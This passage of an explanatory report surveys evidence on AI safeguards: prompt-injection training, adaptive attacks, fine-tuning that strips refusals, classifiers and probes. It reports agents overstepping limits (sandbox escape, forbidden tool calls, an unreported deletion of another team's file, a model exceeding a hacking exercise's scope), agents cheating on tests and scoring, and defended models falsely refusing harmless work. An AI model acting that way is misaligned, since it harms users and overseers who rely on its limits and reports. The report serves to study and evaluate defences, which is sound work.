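Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before training assigns to it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes. At the start both models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the summary and makes the forwarding call a hundred times less likely. With β = 0.1, the bracket is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 100) = 0.53, and the loss falls to 0.46. Doubling the summary's probability alone would lower the loss only to 0.66, so most of the reduction comes from making the forwarding call,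 the attacker's answer, less likely.

SecAlign kept the success rate of even strong automated attacks below 15% on the five models tested, with little loss of general usefulness. Meta later took part in a larger version, Meta SecAlign, and released its weights. This kind of training has side effects on agents because they sometimes need to follow instructions they find in a document, such as the installation steps for software.

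### What current models withstand

OpenAI now trains its models to resist attacks found by GPT-Red, a language model that learned through self-play and was rewarded for finding attacks that work. OpenAI reports that, on an internal copy of a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

A model trained against one attacker might learn to resist only that attacker's methods. OpenAI therefore tested Astra partly with attackers it had kept out of training. These attackers produced half the prompts in a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and all the prompts in a test where the attacker adapts over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models on both. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the classifiers it uses in its products, so the results reflect the weights. But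 OpenAI built both the attackers and the defender. It has also dropped two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

Training protected GPT-5.6 Sol less well against attacks hidden in emails, web pages or tool results than against direct ones. Direct attacks by GPT-Red succeeded about 0.05% of the time and hidden attacks 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Hidden attacks succeeded slightly less often against two other models in the same family, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). These are shares of attack attempts in OpenAI's test environments, and TechRepublic warns against reading them as the chance of a real breach.

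Anthropic's models have improved as well. In a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. As a browser agent, Opus 5 resisted attacks in all 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's claim of near-immunity applies to Claude running in Anthropic's own software, so the weights alone may not explain this result. A small risk could also remain, because if the scenarios were a random sample, a true failure rate of 2.3% would still produce no failures in 129 about one time in twenty.

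The same model can resist attacks well in one setting and poorly in another. VentureBeat reported that 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without external safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them. An attack success rate therefore applies only to the setting in which the model was tested, and a company cannot assume the coding result holds for an assistant that clicks through websites.

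### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. On Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeds about 0.1% of the time. For 100 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, while the reported figure is 5–6%.

Rounding could account for the difference. A true single-attempt rate of 0.055% would give 5.4% after 100 tries, and a rate of 0.15% would give 13.9%. Older models with higher rates are better for checking the formula because rounding affects them less. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

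| Model and setting | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula is close at ten attempts but far too high at a hundred, so the attempts cannot be independent. The simplest explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose that 37% of the scenarios for Opus 4.5 never break and that each attempt on the rest succeeds 7.5% of the time. The average would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly the reported numbers. This is only an illustration, since other mixtures could also fit three numbers. But it suggests that a persistent attacker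 could succeed nearly every time on some tasks even when the average rate is much lower, and the company would want to know whether forwarding files is one of those tasks.

Outside a laboratory, the number of attempts is hard to limit, since an outsider can send the email assistant as many messages as the mail server accepts. If attempts were independent and each worked 0.21% of the time, 300 hostile emails would have a 47% chance of at least one success. The real chance could be far lower, because most criminals are weaker attackers than GPT-Red and an outsider may get no feedback on what failed. But a prompt that works on one employee's assistant will often work on a colleague's, because both run the same weights. An attempt can also repeat without the attacker sending anything more. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in an agent's long-term memory is loaded again each time the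 agent starts.

### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

Researchers who propose a defence often test it on a fixed list of known attacks, so a company can learn little from the results about how it would hold up against attacks adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

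The 12 defences included special prompts and filters as well as training, and the trained defences did no better than the others. The adapted attacks succeeded 100% of the time against StruQ and 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign. In a separate contest with more than 500 participants, people also got past every defence they faced. Some of the automated attacks needed far more access and computing power than a supplier with an email account would have, so the 96% rate doesn't predict how often attacks on an office assistant would succeed. But these results remove the main reason for trusting the original figures, which was that few of the attacks on a list had worked.

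Frontier models have held up better than these research prototypes, but attackers have broken every one tested in a large contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such contest, which led to the benchmark behind the Opus 4.7 figure. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. For most kinds of forbidden behaviour, nearly all the agents violated their limits within 10 to 100 attempts.

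A later contest added a second goal, to hijack the agent without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and that every model failed at least once. The developers can hardly dismiss the result, since the paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as researchers from the American and British government institutes that test AI. OpenAI copied this contest for GPT-Red, whose much higher success rate suggests that hundreds of skilled people had missed many weaknesses.

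Resistance to attack has improved since 2025, but each figure applies only to attackers about as strong as those in the test. Training against a strong automated attacker is the best defence so far, because it lets a developer find and repair weaknesses before release. OpenAI has recently put more effort into it. For Astra, OpenAI says it "invested further into the model layer" of its protections against cyber abuse, after concentrating on classifiers for GPT-5.6. Wolf and colleagues' theorem is a reason to expect some weaknesses to remain. In their model, making bad behaviour rarer only lengthens the prompt needed to produce it.

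### Why further training can remove a limit

All these attacks leave the weights unchanged. Someone who can change the weights has a much easier task, because further training can remove the limits that earlier training put in. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than $0.20. For under $200, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reduced the refusal rate of the largest Llama 2 chat model (70 billion parameters) on harmful requests to about 1%, and the model kept its general abilities.

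Refusal training is easy to remove because it changes only a small part of the model and mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A model learns chemistry and programming from an enormous amount of text, then learns to refuse from a comparatively small amount of further training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that this later training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, where a refusal begins. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open models and found that one pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether each model refused. Suppressing that pattern stopped the refusals and had little effect on the model's other abilities.

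Limits trained into the weights can also weaken by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened safeguards, though less than deliberate attacks did. A company that fine-tunes its email assistant on years of correspondence to teach it the house style could therefore make it refuse fewer harmful requests. The company would need to repeat its safety tests on the new version, since the developer's published results are for the old one.

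When a developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells fine-tuning as a service, it can screen the training data and test the result. It also has to guard the weights. OpenAI, for example, encrypts Astra's weights and has tightened access to them inside the company. When the weights are downloadable, anyone who downloads them can retrain the model without the developer's screening or testing. They also choose which harness to run it in, so any classifier the developer supplies is optional too. Before release, the developer can still influence what the model is able to do and how hard it is to change.

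Tamper-resistant training tries to make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the weights so that the attacks would fail. They reported that their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to the attack or the test could make such safeguards look far weaker. As with prompt injection, attackers can adapt to the defense, but here they can work offline for as long as their budget lasts, and nobody can stop them by closing an account.

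Filtering the pretraining data has held up better, because neither prompting nor further training can easily make a model use knowledge it never acquired. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text after removing material related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of such material, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

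A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in its context, and an agent with a search tool can fetch that information itself. Filtering also works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge. An email assistant needs to know how to attach files, for example, so its developer can't remove from the training data everything it would need to know to leak a client list.

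## Do trained limits still hold when the model acts through tools?

Training can protect the client list only by making the email assistant unwilling to send it. Most safety tests would not show whether that worked, because they look at what a model writes rather than at its tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, which found none that scored a model's refusals and its tool calls together.

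### Why a refusal may not carry over to an action

Harmful text usually contains something a model can learn to recognise, such as the steps for making a poison, but a harmful tool call may not. This is why Li and Zhao place limits on actions outside the model. Cartagena and Teixeira give the example of a database query with the argument "patient_records", which looks the same no matter who asked for it.

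The harm can also build up over several steps. The departing employee could ask the assistant to list all clients whose contracts end this year, then to put the names in a spreadsheet, then to share it with a private address. Each request is ordinary office work. Cartagena and Teixeira cite experiments in which sequences of individually harmless tool calls produced a harmful result more than 90% of the time. To prevent this, a model has to work out what the sequence will lead to and refuse before the last step.

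The way developers train refusals may add to the problem. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. A tool call starts with a function name, so training on written refusals may affect it less. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies below tests it.

### Refusals in text compared with tool calls

Two benchmarks from 2024 first drew attention to the difference between how models handle harmful requests in chat and how they handle them when using tools. AgentHarm measured separately how often agents refused harmful tasks and how much of each task they completed. It found the models "surprisingly compliant" and noted that agents sometimes refused only after running several tools. For BrowserART, Kumar and colleagues gave a GPT-4o browser agent 100 harmful tasks that the model refused in chat, and the agent attempted 98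 of them. People had rewritten the prompts for that test, so the figure combines the effects of the browser and the rewording.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested newer models in February 2026. They set up simulated tools and confidential data in six fields, including medicine, finance and law. In seven scenarios per field, the user requested data they should not get, and five of the seven used a jailbreak. They ran every scenario with three system prompts: a neutral one, one that told the model to check authorisation before calling a tool, and one that encouraged it to use tools freely. This gave 13,533 runs, plus 3,887 control runs with legitimate requests.

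| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | Refused in text but made a forbidden call, neutral prompt | The same, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% | 4% |

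With the safety prompt, the six models refused in text but still made a forbidden tool call in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. GPT-5.2 was the least consistent. When the prompt encouraged tool use, it refused in text 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs. In some runs it replaced personal data with "[REDACTED]" in its answer but included the real values in its tool-call arguments. A company that judged this model by its written refusals would badly overestimate how often it avoids forbidden actions.

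The scoring makes some of these cases look worse than they are. In most of the fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, and the researchers scored only the text of the final answer. A model that opened the records, recognised them as sensitive and refused to share them would therefore count as a failure. Cartagena and Teixeira doubt that this explains much, because 76% of the 219 runs contained exactly one forbidden call. But a model that recognised the problem on reading the data would also make one forbidden call and then refuse. They concede that the order of events does not always show what the model was doing. This explanation can excuse only reading data, because a refusal after an export or an email comes too late.

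Claude led at least partly because it often called no tool at all. With the neutral prompt, this happened in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mostly avoids tools and is no better at choosing among them. That seems too harsh, because declining at the start is the right response to most of these requests, and the comparison leaves out the runs in which Claude did so. Still, the low rates suggest that the trained limit works mainly at the start of a task, and that a model that has begun to help will usually continue.

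In one run, Claude identified a jailbreak, resolved to follow proper security practice, and then requested four production credentials, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The controls did block the requests. In 222 of Claude's 254 failures, according to a rough keyword search, the model likewise recognised a risk and acted anyway. Such a model behaves as though an external constraint exists, which is dangerous when the company has not built one.

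In the experiment, the models attempted forbidden calls about as often when external rules were enforced as when they were not, although the study could have missed a difference smaller than about ten percentage points. But enforcement reduced the share of runs in which personal data appeared in the answer by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

### What training against injection did to small agents

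Safety training on text may carry over poorly to actions. Li and Zhao claim that it also damages the actions themselves. They rely on three earlier studies, all of which they both co-wrote, so the evidence comes from a single research group.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) deals with single prompts. Its hypothesis is that a model trained on examples labelled "harmless" or "attack" learns whatever surface feature separates the two in the training data, such as a suspicious word, the topic, or a position late in the prompt. According to Li and Zhao's summary, adding one word associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, and defended models rejected harmless text placed late in a prompt up to 90% of the time. An email assistant with this flaw might reject a supplier's harmless request to ignore the previous invoice.

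The 47–77% figure comes from *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026). Li and Zhao tested small open models on 97 harmless multi-step tasks from the agent benchmark AgentDojo, with and without StruQ or SecAlign, the two training methods against planted instructions. A model fails the first step if it refuses or produces an invalid action, before it has read anything from a tool.

| Model | Training against injection | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
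|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The damage is real but varies among the defended models. Llama 3 with StruQ failed the first step 77% of the time but still completed 80% of the tasks, so it usually recovered on a later try. Most of its first-step failures were malformed output, which looks more like a lost skill than excessive caution. On 99% of tasks, Mistral with SecAlign kept failing until it ran out of steps. Meta SecAlign failed the first step only 5.2% of the time and completed almost as many tasks as the undefended Llama 3. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* omits this 5.2% rate from its range of 47–77%.

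The claim that such training can make a model less safe comes from the same study. On 289 attack prompts, the undefended Llama 3 refused 82.7%, the StruQ version 37.4% and the SecAlign version 26.7%. But the score counts only refusals as successes. SecAlign trains a model to ignore a planted command and finish the user's task, which would count as a failure. Some of the prompts were also jailbreaks by the user, which neither method was built to stop. The drop was not universal either, since Mistral refused slightly more attacks with StruQ than without it (18.0% against 12.8%).

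These results are weak evidence about frontier models. The tested models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the standard recipes for StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune on ordinary instructions and answers, which probably explains why some models lost the ability to format tool calls. OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models against injection, and those models work in agents, so the training does not have to ruin tool use. The study is more relevant to a company that downloads a small open model and applies such a defence itself. That company should test whether the fine-tuned model can still complete tasks before it looks at the attack success rate.

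### How much authority models take in ordinary use

The third study, *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), does test frontier models, and without any attacker. It measures whether models choose the least privileged option that can do the job. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, received requests about email, online shopping and files. On 600 requests, the model had to pick a "skill", a written description of how to do a kind of task and what the model may access. On another 1,543, it received a skill and had to pick the tools. Each skill and tool had a hidden privilege level from 0 (viewing only) to 4 (bulk or administrative control).

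The models tended to choose broad tools because these needed fewer details. To share the draft budget with Priya, for example, an assistant might have to give a narrow tool the file, the recipient and the type of access, but a tool that opens the entire finance folder might need only her name. The models chose more privilege than the task needed, or gave no usable answer, in 36–53% of skill choices and 45–67% of tool choices. The failure rate reached up to 92% when a broader option was more convenient.

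Li and Zhao state that least-privilege behaviour holds for under 15% of requests. That figure comes from the end-to-end success rate in *FORTIS*, which ranges from 6.4% to 14.3%. The rate appears to be the product of two averages. Claude Opus 4.7 picked exactly the right skill 54.8% of the time and exactly the right tools 26.1% of the time, which multiply to 14.3%. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives 6.4%.

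Requiring an exact match is also stricter than requiring restraint, because a model that picks too few tools fails too. If only excess and empty answers count as failures, Opus 4.7 passes 64.5% of skill choices and 52.6% of tool choices, and would pass both about 34% of the time if the two are independent. These figures may still understate its restraint, because the benchmark counts any tool outside the minimal set as excess, even a harmless one. Li and Zhao's other claim, that models abstain on under 1.5% of cases, holds for six of the ten models on the tool choices, but GPT-5.4 gave no usable answer 22.8% of the time.

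Even for the best model in the test, the corrected figure of a third is poor. Some of the excess may be default behavior, because the prompt for choosing skills did not tell the models to use as little privilege as possible, and they never saw the privilege levels. But even when a skill's description explicitly stated which actions it permitted, models still chose tools beyond that scope, with failure rates as high as 96%. In the benchmark, models only chose from a list, so no excessive call ran. For a company, the easy remedy is to leave the folder-wide tool out of the assistant's tool list.

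### What training contributes where no rule applies

A company cannot remove every broad tool or write a rule for every way to misuse the ones it needs. Where it can do neither, the model's own restraint is the only limit left, and models differ enormously in how much restraint they have. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

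In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A permission check would probably have allowed the deletion, since the agent's job was to delete files.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All the models faced the same scenarios, so most of this variation must come from the models. With 25 scenarios, chance could explain small differences, such as Astra's 0.8% against 1.1% for its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, but not the 62-point gap between Astra and Flash. The tracker's data don't show which part of the training made the difference. The highest and lowest rates could also reflect general ability, because an agent that can do the task properly has less reason to cheat.

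Anthropic has run a similar comparison of its own models. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes they had deliberately weakened, and placed something useful for the task outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) gives the detailed figures in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. The test covered more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of sandbox, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Mythos 5 used what it found without reasonable authorisation in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 in 0.6% to 1.6%.

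The sandboxes were equally weak for all the models, so the improvement came from the models themselves. Anthropic has not fully established the cause, but suspects that training on examples and environments with boundaries helped. The newest models still reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios, so they improved much more in how they used the access than in whether they looked for it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access. The model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off, and the exercise relied on a simulated target network and on the model to stay inside it.

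### How far explicit instructions reduce overstepping

The easiest addition is to tell the model where the boundary is. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures of this kind reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. According to Yang, the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. The reduction was at least 68%, and the newest models then reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. When Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses and had a classifier check each command, unauthorised use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that these rates do not predict how often agents overstep in real use, and that the measures cannot replace a properly configured sandbox.

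Li, Feng and Sun's agent, by contrast, ignored explicit restrictions in 63% of tasks. But they selected tasks that involved conflict, whereas the Siren tasks were routine work that included a temptation. The models in Siren were also newer and made by Anthropic, so a company cannot expect the same reduction from every model.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated at a rate of 33.0%. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure reduced this to 8.5%. The effect varied between models, though. Eight still passed exercises by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test's own infrastructure,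 so the prompt partly redirected the cheating.

Some models acknowledge a rule and then break it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it leaves the scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. In AISI examples reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol voiced concern about prohibited actions and carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but granted itself exceptions. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the language model that reviews the runs may miss cases.

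After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on the configuration of its test environments. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists layers the company had needed, including explicit boundaries in the prompt, checks that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene in real time.

Other text in the context, including text from other agents, can also weaken a model's restraint. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents that shared a record of their work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 34% still did so when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated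 again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. A low cheating rate for a model working alone is weak evidence about the same model in a team, and a company that runs several agents would do well to delete a cheat from the shared record as soon as it finds one.

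## How much do classifiers and monitors add?

An agent that has already begun to help with a harmful request is a poor judge of its next step. A classifier is a separate program that makes this judgement and can block a message or command regardless of the agent's reasons for it. The clearest way to measure how much classifiers add to training is to test the same model with and without them. Anthropic has published such tests for chemical and biological weapons.

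### From written rules to a working classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They focused on universal jailbreaks because an amateur would need reliable answers to many questions in a row. They illustrate this with an attacker who gets a detailed answer to each question 60% of the time. If a process had ten steps that each needed a detailed answer, the attacker would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. Real attackers could try again or look elsewhere for the missing steps, so the actual protection would be smaller.

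The developer first writes a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that describe forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, forbidden content includes ways to acquire restricted chemicals and scale up their production, while permitted content includes lists of common medicines and explanations of school chemistry. Without the rules for permitted content, the classifier would block far more ordinary questions.

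A language model without safety training then writes requests that cover each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. To add variety, Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreaks. It also adds ordinary harmless requests. Because the examples come from the rules, the developer can cover a new danger by editing the constitution and generating new data.

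Anthropic fine-tuned language models on these examples to make an input classifier, which reads the request, and an output classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the software cuts the answer off, so the user may receive a harmless opening but not the rest.

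The code that blocks an answer can fail even when the classifier is right. During Anthropic's first large test, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found the error.

### What the classifiers added to training

For that test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. No report answered all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

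Sharma and colleagues then ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against versions of the model with fewer protections.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that worked on the unprotected model, and the classifiers stopped about 96% of the rest. The comparison probably understates the effect of safety training, because many participants had reworded their questions until they seemed harmless, which left little reason to refuse them. The test also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much easier to jailbreak than current models.

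A second test ran 5,681 jailbreak attempts, of kinds left out of the training data, against cheaper classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. With safety training alone, 86% of the attempts succeeded, and adding the classifiers cut that to under 5%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With the prototype's broader rules, the same method produced false positives on about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, so the false-positive rate depends heavily on how much content the rules cover.

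These attempts came from a fixed set that nobody had adapted to the new classifiers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that adaptive attacks can defeat defences that do well on such sets, so the 5% figure probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Probes and cheaper screening

The two classifiers each had only part of the information, since the output classifier never saw the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with one classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This increased compute by 50%. To reduce it, the paper added a first classifier that uses less compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. The first classifier refuses nothing itself, so many false alarms are acceptable.

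In the final version, the first stage is a probe. A language model computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ from the SecAlign loss turns z into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

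A single misleading word can produce a high score, so during training the probe's score, z, is averaged over 16 tokens. Suppose one token scores 6 and the other fifteen score −2. The first token alone would give a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average is −1.5, which gives 18%. In use, a running average limits the effect of single words in the same way. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's z plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so a low score from the classifier can offset a false alarm from the probe.

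A probe is partly inside the model and partly outside it. It reads the model's internal state, so a company that only rents access to the model cannot build one, and the developer has to fit a new probe for each new model. But it leaves the model's weights unchanged, and blocking does not depend on the model's cooperation. Ball and colleagues object that a filter is usually much weaker than the model it guards. A probe partly answers this objection because it uses the stronger model's own computation, but as a weighted sum it may still be too simple to catch the contrived models in their proofs.

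Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if it produced answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | High-risk weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
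| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system clearly uses much less compute than the first. Whether it is more robust is less certain, because attackers found so few weaknesses. If it were as weak as the first, there would still be about a 12% chance of attackers finding at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts. The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but the table gives only 0.073% for the older design, so the probe cannot explain most of that drop.

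Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last system in about 1,700 hours of attempts. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### What moving the threshold costs

Someone has to choose the score above which a classifier blocks a request. The invented results below are for a classifier that reads 100,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones.

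| Block if the score exceeds | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 5,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 20 more harmful requests and blocks 450 more harmless ones, or 22.5 for each extra harmful one stopped. Lowering it again to 0.1 stops only 8 more harmful requests and blocks another 4,500 harmless ones, or about 560 for each. The second step makes sense only if missing a harmful request is at least 560 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That may well be true of a request for help with a nerve agent, but it is hardly true of a request to write spam. At the lowest threshold, 98% of the requests that the classifier blocks are harmless.

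Sharma and colleagues first set a limit on false positives. For example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on a public collection of longer conversations. The researchers then tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within that limit.

The developer can also improve the tradeoff between false positives and false negatives. A better classifier produces fewer of both, and if the system responds with something milder than refusal, each false positive does less harm.

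### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic used a milder response when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, in June 2026. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). If a classifier fires, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes the same arrangement.

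This design lets a developer give different customers different limits without training a separate model for each. For example, Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Trained limits are harder to vary by customer, although OpenAI does this to some extent by training Astra to respond to a flag on risky users.

Comparing the two models also shows directly what the classifiers add. When Anthropic ran hacking evaluations on Fable 5 with the classifiers set to block, the model made no progress on the tasks, although Mythos 5, which has the same weights, was by Anthropic's account the best model in the world at cybersecurity. Those evaluations included no attempts to evade the safeguards. In a separate bug bounty, outside attackers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But the UK AI Security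 Institute made progress towards one in brief testing, so the bounty may have been too short to find one.

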